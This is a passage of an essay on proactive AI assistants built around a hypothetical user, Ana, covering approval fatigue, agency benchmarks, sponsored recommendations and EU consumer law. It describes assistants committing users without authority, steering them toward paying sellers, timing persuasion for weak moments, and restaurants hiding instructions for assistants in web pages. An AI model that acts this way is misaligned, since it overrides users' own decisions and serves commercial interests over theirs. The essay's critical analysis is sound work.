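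Software could instead predict which permissions Ana would grant and ask her fewer questions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a model predicted people's choices about sharing data with 94.4% accuracy when it was confident. Its accuracy was 66.9% for people whose earlier choices it hadn't seen, and improved with one to four examples of their choices. However, a model trained on Ana's approvals learns her preferences only if she meant to approve what she did.

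### When approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests for permission. That could be reasonable, since most of the requests are probably for harmless commands. So Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

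Fatigue explains only part of this, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They were working in a test environment, where a mistake would do them no harm, and might have read more carefully on their own computers. Anthropic was also arguing for its own alternative, "auto mode", in which a model reviews each action so the user doesn't have to. That model blocked 89% of the same commands.

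Many requests also lack the information people need to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A programmer who approves a short command to run a script may not know what the script does. The equivalent for Ana would be a button marked "Send reply?" that didn't mention Thursday's rehearsal.

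The same programmers reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of its single requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but they also arrive less often and describe what is at stake in ordinary language. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment, by Zhou and colleagues, in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way rather than at the end. For Ana, the natural point is the choice between dinner and choir. Once she has chosen dinner, the assistant hardly needs her approval to book a table for half past seven.

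Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the consequences and how rushed they were. The researchers recommend that an agent's request make clear whether the user can reverse the action, and that designers not treat repeated approval as a settled preference. They also recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If Ana turns down a table, for example, she should be able to indicate whether she dislikes the restaurant or isn't going to dinner.

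An approval is a real decision if Ana understands what will happen, can refuse about as easily as accept, and would have answered differently if her reasons had been different. A designer can check the first two by looking at the screen. To check the third, the assistant could occasionally show her a plan with an obvious mistake, if she had agreed to this beforehand. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with images of fake weapons. If Ana approves a dinner in the wrong city, she isn't reading the plans. Such tests would be irritating, though, and she might start to distrust plans that were fine.

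Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps. An automated check may well be safer than people approving actions by reflex, and it would spare them many pointless questions. But a check designed to catch destructive or irreversible actions is unlikely to stop an assistant from politely accepting a dinner invitation. A designer who removes the pointless questions still has to keep the few about how Ana wants to live.

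### Thinking before the suggestion arrives

When the assistant does ask, the timing of its suggestion matters. "Cognitive forcing", a term from medicine, means interrupting a quick judgement so that people think before settling on it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in 2021, in an experiment with about 200 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to make a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed bad suggestions less often than people who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation.

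However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on bad advice, so a company that chose its design by user ratings would probably drop the most effective one. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited most from the designs, so even the most effective design would do least for people who are least inclined to think a suggestion over.

Ana's assistant could use the same method by asking "Dinner or choir on Thursday?" before it drafts anything. Warnings about bias failed to protect people in the autocomplete experiments, but here Ana would answer before seeing a draft that could sway her. The method wouldn't work if the assistant asked forty questions a week, because she would soon type anything to get the draft. It would also be a poor fit for someone who finds it hard to start without a draft to react to.

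Koralus wants assistants to go further and help people examine their answers. He contrasts rhetoric, which changes people's minds for some practical purpose, with philosophy as Socrates practised it. A good question can change someone's view and still leave it her own, because she changes it by her own standards, even if someone else asked the question. Koralus calls the aim "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it no matter which relevant questions she considered.

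One of his examples is a hurried customer who normally orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice after long reflection. If the delivery app puts up a large sign about today's most popular dish, fear of missing out may lead him to order that instead. He still has all his options, but he would change his mind if asked a few questions about what he wants from a meal.

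Koralus models the assistant on a philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions about a subject but doesn't mind if they disagree with the tutor's conclusions. Ana's assistant might ask whether she still wants to miss fewer rehearsals, as she resolved in January, and how she would feel about not seeing her friend until next month. If she still chose dinner after considering both, the choice would be more securely hers.

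He accepts that endless questions would paralyse people. For example, someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't ask whether there are better friends at another table. He also accepts that questions can manipulate, so the assistant must itself be seeking the truth. In his design, the questions would come from communities that the user chooses to join. The user would own and control the system, and it would keep her deliberations private.

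The difficulty is choosing the questions. Asking first about January's resolution favours choir, while starting with the friend favours dinner. Ana also has only a minute to spare, whereas a tutor has a whole term with a student. As an early sign that his goal is realistic, Koralus cites an experiment in which conversations with an AI lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But that AI was arguing for a conclusion, and "dinner matters more" isn't true or false in the way a conspiracy theory is. His proposal still needs a test on personal choices, which should check whether people reach different answers when the assistant changes the order of its questions.

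### Is meaningful control possible?

These methods all assume that Ana can control her assistant if it has the right settings and asks the right questions. Kuilman and colleagues are less sure. They start from "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons. In their version, a system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people concerned, and someone has to be responsible for what it does. That person needn't be in control when something goes wrong. A drunk driver who is unable to steer is still responsible for a crash, because he chose to drink and then drive. Ana could likewise be responsible for a message her assistant sends while she is asleep, provided she knew what she had permitted.

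They then describe a dilemma about which of Ana's wishes the assistant should follow. It could do what she would want if she had more time and information. Its choices might be better, but she would find it harder to tell a wise choice from a mistake, and might accept a bad one because she thought the assistant knew best. If it followed only her present wishes, she could check its choices more easily, but it might keep her in a poor routine.

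A system can also be under meaningful control without being under the user's control. Kuilman and colleagues imagine an assistant that rules out flights because other people's interests outweigh the traveller's wish to arrive quickly. Someone other than the traveller has made this decision and can answer for it. People also differ in how well they can understand an assistant and step in, so a design that gives Ana control may not give it to an elderly member of her choir.

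They conclude that designers can't yet say what meaningful control requires, because nobody has settled what these assistants are for. This objection is stronger against an assistant for everything than against one with a limited job. Ana can understand what an assistant may do with restaurant bookings, notice when it goes wrong, and take responsibility for having allowed it. Narrow permissions like this one make control easier, but fifty of them might interact in ways she can't foresee, and control would then be as hard as with an assistant for everything.

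### Counting the futures left open

Designers could also give the assistant a goal that doesn't depend on guessing what Ana wants. One candidate is empowerment, which Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, describe as the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future states of its environment. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced the measure in 2005. In symbols:

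Empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the person's action, *S* is the state that follows, and *I* is how much information the action carries about that state. The maximum is over all the probabilities she could assign to her actions. When each action reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes she can reach.

Suppose Ana can spend Thursday at choir, at dinner, at the cinema or at home. With four distinguishable outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the assistant then makes an irreversible booking, so that she ends up at dinner whatever she does, her empowerment falls to log₂ 1, or 0 bits. If she can only keep the dinner or try to swap it for choir, her empowerment is 1 bit when the swap always works, but about 0.32 bits when it works half the time, because unreliable control counts for less.

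An assistant with this goal would avoid irreversible bookings even if it was certain that she wanted the dinner. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed this approach as an alternative to inferring people's goals, and it had some success when people steered a simulated vehicle with a computer's help. It is appealing when an assistant has little idea what someone is trying to do.

The main objection is that empowerment measures how many options a person has, regardless of which ones matter to her. Four restaurants on Thursday count as 2 bits, while a choice between dinner and choir counts as only 1. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore give Ana the four restaurants, even if she cared only about still being able to go and sing. It would also discourage her from promising a friend "I'll be there", because the promise rules out other plans for that evening. Yet making and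 keeping such commitments is a large part of how people govern their lives.

A designer could try to fix the measure by weighting the options. Sturgeon and colleagues mention a related notion of power, which concerns how well someone could pursue many different goals. If the average gave more weight to goals Ana might have, choir would count for more than a fourth restaurant. But then the assistant would have to predict what matters to her, which the measure was meant to avoid. Empowerment seems more useful as a warning than as a goal, so the assistant should ask first when an action would sharply reduce what Ana can do.

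### Testing whether models support agency

Sturgeon and colleagues' main contribution is a test of how far chatbots support people's agency, and they mention empowerment only in passing. They chose six behaviours and had an AI model write 500 simulated requests for each. Another model marked the chatbots' answers, deducting points for specific faults.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average for 25 models |
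|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information instead of guessing | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Helping a user act on an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, without steering her towards money or convenience | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim that the user hasn't asked about | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Declining to make a major life decision for the user | 39.2% |
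| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

To check the AI's marking, 468 people assessed 900 of the answers. The AI agreed with their average verdict more closely than individual people did (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). That makes its marks about as credible as a crowd's, but people disagreed so much that their average verdict is not a firm standard.

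Newer models weren't consistently better. Four of the latest, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81% for asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored under 10%. But Claude models' scores for maintaining social boundaries fell in one generation from about 90% to between 12% and 24%. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the assistants now on sale.

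It is also debatable whether some of the six behaviours support agency. In the test of important decisions, the user explicitly asks the model to decide and gives reasons, such as stress. A model earns points by declining, but a person who knowingly hands over a decision may be exercising her autonomy. Sturgeon and colleagues recognise that people will disagree about such cases and say that developers shouldn't treat the scores as targets.

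The larger gap for anticipatory assistance is that nearly all the tests begin with a request and end after one reply. Only the tests of whether an assistant corrects misinformation come close to measuring initiative. A test for Ana's assistant would put a conflicting invitation in a simulated inbox and give the assistant some standing permissions. It would then record whether the assistant asked about the conflict, whether it wrote a draft before the user answered, and whether it still kept to its permissions a month later.

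### Ana's assistant, redesigned

Ana first gives the assistant permission to file newsletters and to hold restaurant tables that are free to cancel, as long as it writes only to the restaurant. It may never write to the choir. She has resolved to miss fewer rehearsals, so she asks it to remind her of that resolution when an invitation clashes with one. The permissions expire after the summer concert.

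A message from Ana's friend arrives on Monday. The assistant holds a table and otherwise waits for Ana to read the message. If she hasn't by evening, it tells her that her friend has suggested dinner on Thursday, when she has choir at seven, and asks which she would like to do. It doesn't show her a draft reply. When she answers "dinner", it gives her the reminder she asked for, but only once. She still wants to go, so it confirms the table and drafts an acceptance for her to send. She writes the apology to the choir herself. On Sunday, the assistant sends her a short list of what it did that week and what it noticed but left alone.

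This takes about as much time as the old arrangement. People in Yan's experiment who allowed or refused each action spent about eight seconds on each one. At that rate, Ana's 40 approvals took a little over five minutes a week. Suppose that standing permissions now cover 30 of the 40, six still need a quick approval, and four are real questions that take a minute each. Those ten would take just under five minutes a week, and a five-minute monthly review of the permissions would bring the weekly total to about six. These proportions are invented, but they suggest that the burden is mostly mental effort rather than time. Answering four questions about what she wants is more tiring than tapping "approve" 40 times, and the questions may come on evenings when she would rather not think about anything.

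She will also miss out on some help. If she doesn't see the question until Wednesday night, her friend may have made other plans. Using the earlier figures for Ana's dinner, asking when the assistant is 95% sure of her answer leaves her 0.2 units worse off than if it had acted. If she overlooks one question in ten, the difference rises to about 0.4. The redesign is worthwhile only if she values deciding for herself at least that much.

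The drawbacks would be greater for the choir member who loses track of time. He may not answer a question until the rehearsal is over, and he may never get round to setting permissions. He might do better with an assistant that reminds him without being asked, shows him a draft straight away, and sends its weekly list to both him and someone he trusts. That person would know when he had stopped going to choir, which he might prefer to keep to himself.

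## Whose interests does the assistant serve, and what binds its provider?

The redesigned assistant asks Ana about Thursday before it drafts anything, but it still chooses which table to hold. If one restaurant pays the assistant's maker for each booking, the maker has a conflict of interest, because it earns more when the assistant picks that restaurant, even if Ana would prefer another. The maker can also have a conflict without such payments, for example if it owns a reservation service and wants that service to grow.

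### Options that Ana never sees

A search page at least shows a paid result next to unpaid ones, but an assistant that holds one table for Ana gives her nothing to compare it with. To check its choice, she would have to look through the restaurants herself, which is the chore she wanted to avoid.

Keeping records of her bookings wouldn't help Ana much. Suppose a fair assistant would pick a restaurant that pays its maker half the time, and Ana's does so 60% of the time. She would need about 190 bookings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. If she ate out once a week, that would take nearly four years, and she would also have to know which restaurants paid. The company could find the same bias quickly in the records of a few thousand users.

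Some sellers try to keep assistants out, so a missing option isn't always a sign of favouritism. Amazon went to court over Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity, and won a preliminary injunction. An American appeals court has since overturned the injunction, according to the law firm William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). If a restaurant's website turned Ana's assistant away, she might never learn that the restaurant had a table.

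An assistant can also encourage people to spend money when no seller has paid for the suggestion. One of the sample messages in Meta's publicity for Muse reads "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" A parent who would otherwise have made a ghost costume from an old sheet may say yes, and the one they buy may be good value.

### From attention to intention

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn expect companies to compete for this kind of influence. In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), they start from the "attention economy", in which companies compete for people's limited attention, and think language models could create a market in signals of what people intend to do. They expect large technology companies to compete for this market first because those companies already have the data and computing infrastructure.

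In such a market, a company would connect a person's later choices with what she pays attention to and how she writes. Chaudhary, quoted by the University of Cambridge, predicts that advertisers will find lasting intentions especially profitable to identify and target. A language model could also cheaply adapt its approach to a person's vocabulary, politics, age or liking for flattery.

Ana's assistant has data showing that her friend has invited her, that she hasn't answered, and that she resolved in January to miss fewer rehearsals. A restaurant might pay more to reach her now than after she has decided. Conversable Economist's *Will AI bring an intention economy* (2025) relates this idea to the economist Herbert Simon's point that organisations need ways to take in a lot of information and pass on only the relevant part. An assistant does this for one person, and its maker strongly influences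 what counts as relevant.

Chaudhary and Penn's argument relies on technology executives' statements about their plans, so it is better evidence of the companies' ambitions than of a working market. Search engines have also sold advertisers access to people's intentions for more than twenty years. Assistants add the possibility that the same system both learns an intention and helps to form it.

According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google put ads in its AI-written search summaries in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. The ChatGPT ads reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

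### Tests of sponsored recommendations

*Just Ask for a Table* tested how chatbots respond when the business running them gently steers them towards sponsored products. It covered ten open models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. A short instruction from the user cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average in the open models, and to zero in OpenAI's two.

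The instruction asked the model for a table, which presumably helps by making it set out the alternatives. But a user has to know to ask for one, and someone who receives an unrequested suggestion hasn't asked for anything. Ana could make it a standing instruction, but she would then have to read a table of restaurants before every dinner. The trials also measured what models recommended, which may differ from what people would have bought.

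*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) shows how to study the buyers. Participants chose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. One chatbot placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and another had instructions to nudge people towards them. The experiment recorded whether people picked a sponsored book, whether they would rather keep their book or take a dollar, and whether they could identify the promoted books. The dollar offer is a useful check because someone who picks a sponsored book and then prefers a dollar hardly values the book, but a company that counts only selections would record a success.

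A 2024 experiment by Brian Tang and colleagues suggests that people often miss such advertising. The researchers gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, labelled ads, or unlabelled ads woven into its answers. Participants had trouble detecting the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. User ratings would therefore be a poor safeguard against such advertising, as they were in the Claude study, where users rated potentially disempowering conversations above average.

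Participants in these experiments had come to the chatbot or the search page for help. Someone who gets a suggestion before she has thought of buying anything has no request to compare it with, which might make a sponsored suggestion harder to recognise or make her more suspicious. Testing this would require comparing the same sponsored suggestion with and without a request.

### What the companies promise

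Meta says that Muse contains no advertising and that conversations with it stay out of Meta's advertising systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, calls the second promise "a policy rather than a property of the system". That would change if Meta released its planned version, in which the company couldn't observe what happens in a user's workspace. Even then, Meta could take a commission on purchases without breaking either promise, because a commission isn't an advertisement and Meta could collect it without sending any conversation to its advertising systems.

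When OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from answers, not let them influence what ChatGPT says, and keep conversations private from advertisers. Separation is simple when an ad appears underneath a reply, but harder when an assistant holds a restaurant table, because a single booking has no separate place for an ad. To keep its promise there, OpenAI would have to make sure that payments never affect which restaurant a dot chooses.

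Some providers have published descriptions of how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, including by leaving out relevant facts or emphasising some over others. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to decide matters in their own lives, and not to influence them by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Anthropic also tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when it advises people. Anthropic has separately promised to keep ads out of Claude.

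The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Ana could likewise be happy to forget how to book a table. But an assistant that changes what Ana approves of could also make her approve of relying on it.

Both companies also let other businesses build products on their models and give the models instructions, within limits. A restaurant chain could make an assistant that suggests only its own restaurants. A rule against a model having its own agenda doesn't prevent that. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the steering came from the business running the chatbot.

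A written commitment also isn't evidence of how a model behaves. Anthropic's models scored poorly on avoiding value manipulation in Sturgeon and colleagues' tests, but those models came out before the constitution, so the result doesn't show whether it has helped. Public promises have some legal force because the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken one as a deceptive practice. But someone first has to discover the breach, and the company holds most of the records.

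### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025, under Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A practice is banned only if it meets every element of the ban.

Suppose a restaurant pays the company that makes Ana's assistant, and the assistant describes that restaurant as the best match for her. It asks her at ten at night about dinner, because she tends to say yes then, and it drafts only an acceptance.

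| Element | What the Act requires | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Probably met by calling a paid choice the best match. The timing is less clear. |
| Material distortion | The aim or effect of distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful. She doesn't know about the payment, but she knows about her friend and the choir. |
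| Changed decision | A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Hard to prove for a single evening |
| Significant harm | Harm that the practice causes or is reasonably likely to cause to the person, someone else or a group | Almost certainly not met by a mediocre dinner and a missed rehearsal |

The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, which don't bind courts, interpret the first element broadly. A system may count as manipulative even if it learned the technique in training and nobody at the company intended it. This could cover an assistant that learned on its own that ten o'clock works best. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, such as transparent personalised recommendations. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, but the harm element matters more in Ana's case.

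The guidelines cover physical, psychological and economic harm, and take into account how severe it is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects. Suppose a biased assistant costs ten million users €12 a year each, or €120 million in total. Because the Act mentions harm to a group, a regulator could argue that the total is significant. A company would reply that many trivial losses don't amount to one significant harm, and the wording of the ban doesn't settle the question.

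The ban fits displacement even less well than it fits steering. It applies when a technique causes someone to take a decision, but in the original story Ana took no decision, because the assistant accepted the invitation before she had read it.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. This could protect the choir member who loses track of time if his difficulty counts as a disability and an assistant used it to sell him one expensive subscription after another. The ban also requires significant harm, so it probably wouldn't cover persuading him to order a few unnecessary dinners.

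### Platforms and sellers

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It has no harm threshold. But as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. An online platform, such as a marketplace or social network, stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. An assistant that reads Ana's private messages and books her a table doesn't do that, so Article 25 probably doesn't apply to it.

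The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits all traders from concealing commercial intent when this is likely to change a consumer's decision about a purchase. So the assistant's maker may already be breaking the law if it hides a restaurant's payment from Ana. The directive also specifically bans unlabelled paid results in answers to a consumer's search query. An unrequested suggestion doesn't answer a query, so a regulator would have to rely on the general rule.

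The directive protects "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something and from whom. That includes Ana's choice of restaurant but usually not her choice between her friend and the choir, which matters more to her.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation to replace the directive. It keeps the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices and adds new ones for digital markets. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, now have to consider the proposal. The regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force, so it doesn't protect anyone yet.

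Article 10 of the proposal would extend a ban much like the one in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act to every trader with an online interface. A list of practices that are always unfair would include ten manipulative designs, or "dark patterns". According to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report, one of them is making the highlighted option look like the only one. A screen with a drafted acceptance and no drafted refusal comes close. But Ana's reply to her friend isn't a commercial transaction, so the rule might apply only if the draft also committed her to the paid table.

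Article 26 deals with software that can make contracts for a consumer. William Fry notes that its definition is broad enough to include software that reorders household supplies without being asked. The first time someone used such a system, she would have to choose one of three settings:

- She confirms every contract.
- She confirms only some contracts, according to criteria she sets, such as a maximum price.
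- She confirms nothing, and the system makes contracts by itself.

She could change the setting at any time. Because she has to choose, the company can't make full autonomy the default and count on her leaving it there.

Even under the third setting, if the system's provider received a payment for proposing a contract or had a conflict of interest with the seller, the system would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation before going ahead. An assistant funded by subscriptions could therefore book a table without asking, while one funded by restaurants would have to ask about each sponsored table. CIOtrends reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor in Osnabrück, says this should stop AI agents from becoming "double agents". He writes in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' comments, that the proposal closes gaps left by the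 AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The Commission's impact assessment cites his work on AI agents, so he isn't an independent judge of the proposal.

The rule has gaps too. CIOtrends reports that a law firm is unsure whether a commission paid only after a sale counts as payment for proposing a contract. If it doesn't, and isn't a conflict of interest either, companies could avoid the rule by changing when they get paid. It is also unclear whether a shop's own assistant would always have a conflict of interest when it recommends the shop's goods. National law would determine who bears the loss when an assistant misunderstands an instruction, and whether Ana's free, cancellable reservation is a contract.

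Restaurants could also try to manipulate the assistant directly, for instance by hiding instructions for it on their web pages. William Fry points out that Article 10 doesn't mention this. Other rules might apply, depending on whether the assistant's decision counts as the consumer's own.

The proposal would do little to stop an assistant from timing adverts for when someone is easier to persuade. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a ban on advertising based on profiling, including personalised recommendations, if the trader uses especially sensitive data or knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor. Health data would count as sensitive, so an assistant couldn't use Ana's depression to choose which restaurant to advertise. Data showing that she is tired at ten o'clock, or misses her friends, might not count. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog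 notes that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but that the article on personalised advertising doesn't include one.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. She advises European Digital Rights, which campaigns for stronger rules. Her objection applies well to the conflict rule, which relies on Ana reading a disclosure before pressing a button that she may press by reflex.

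Disclosure can also make advice worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people guessing didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. An assistant wouldn't feel that disclosure entitled it to exaggerate, as a person might, but Ana could still discount its advice too little.

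Another part of the proposal, which relies less on Ana's attention, would let courts and authorities order companies to disclose how an online practice works, with protection for trade secrets. They could then check thousands of bookings to see whether the assistant favors restaurants that pay, which Ana could not tell from her own bookings alone. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal as a whole would adequately protect people who use AI agents.

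### Should an assistant be as loyal as a lawyer?

Some scholars would go further and make providers fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, has to act loyally and with care for someone who relies on them. If Ana hired a lawyer to negotiate a lease, he couldn't secretly take money from the landlord, even if the lease was a good one. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that many online companies should be "information fiduciaries", because people trust them with personal information and can't easily check how they use it.

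This describes Ana's position well. Her assistant's maker knows far more about her than she knows about it, and can act in her name. A duty of loyalty would prohibit the assistant from choosing a table to earn a commission. A duty of care would require it to check her calendar before accepting an invitation. Neither duty would require her to prove that one bad dinner caused her significant harm, though lawmakers would have to decide what remedy she should get.

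Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in 2019. They argued that a company that earns its money from advertising can't put its users first without changing its business, and that its directors also owe duties to shareholders. The point about shareholders is weaker, because directors have to obey the law while they pursue profits, and a statute could require them to put users first. The point about advertising is stronger, because a provider that put users first might have to give up much of the income that lets it offer the assistant without charge.

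Muse has a free tier and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. If providers responded to a duty of loyalty by ending free service, anyone who couldn't afford $240 a year would lose the assistant. For a person who relies on its reminders to get to rehearsal, that could be a greater loss of autonomy than an occasional sponsored dinner. But a duty of loyalty needn't rule out every payment. Lawyers can sometimes act despite a conflict of interest if the client gives informed consent, and the proposed conflict rule is similar.

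Vagueness is a harder problem for a duty to serve Ana's best interests. On Thursday, it might be better for her to see her friend or to go to choir, and a provider that could be sued for choosing wrongly might press her to keep her January resolution. The duty would then encourage paternalism. A narrower duty, not to put the provider's interests ahead of hers, avoids much of this problem. A court could decide whether a commission influenced the choice of restaurant without deciding how Ana should spend her evening.

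William Fry reads the proposed conflict rule as a narrow duty of this kind, "written as a product specification". Providers can build such a rule into software and regulators can test it, whereas courts would need years of cases to clarify a general duty of loyalty. But a specific rule covers only the conflicts its drafters thought of. Suppose a provider made its assistant suggest more restaurant dinners because active users renew their subscriptions. The rule might not apply because no restaurant had paid, but a general duty of loyalty could cover the conflict.

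Neither kind of duty would ensure that Ana made the decision herself. A lawyer normally follows the client's instructions about her goals and uses his own judgement mainly about how to achieve them. An assistant could be perfectly loyal to Ana and still accept a dinner invitation without any such instruction, because it predicts she would say yes. To protect her choice as well as her money, lawmakers would need a separate rule that the assistant may not make personal commitments in her name without her authority.
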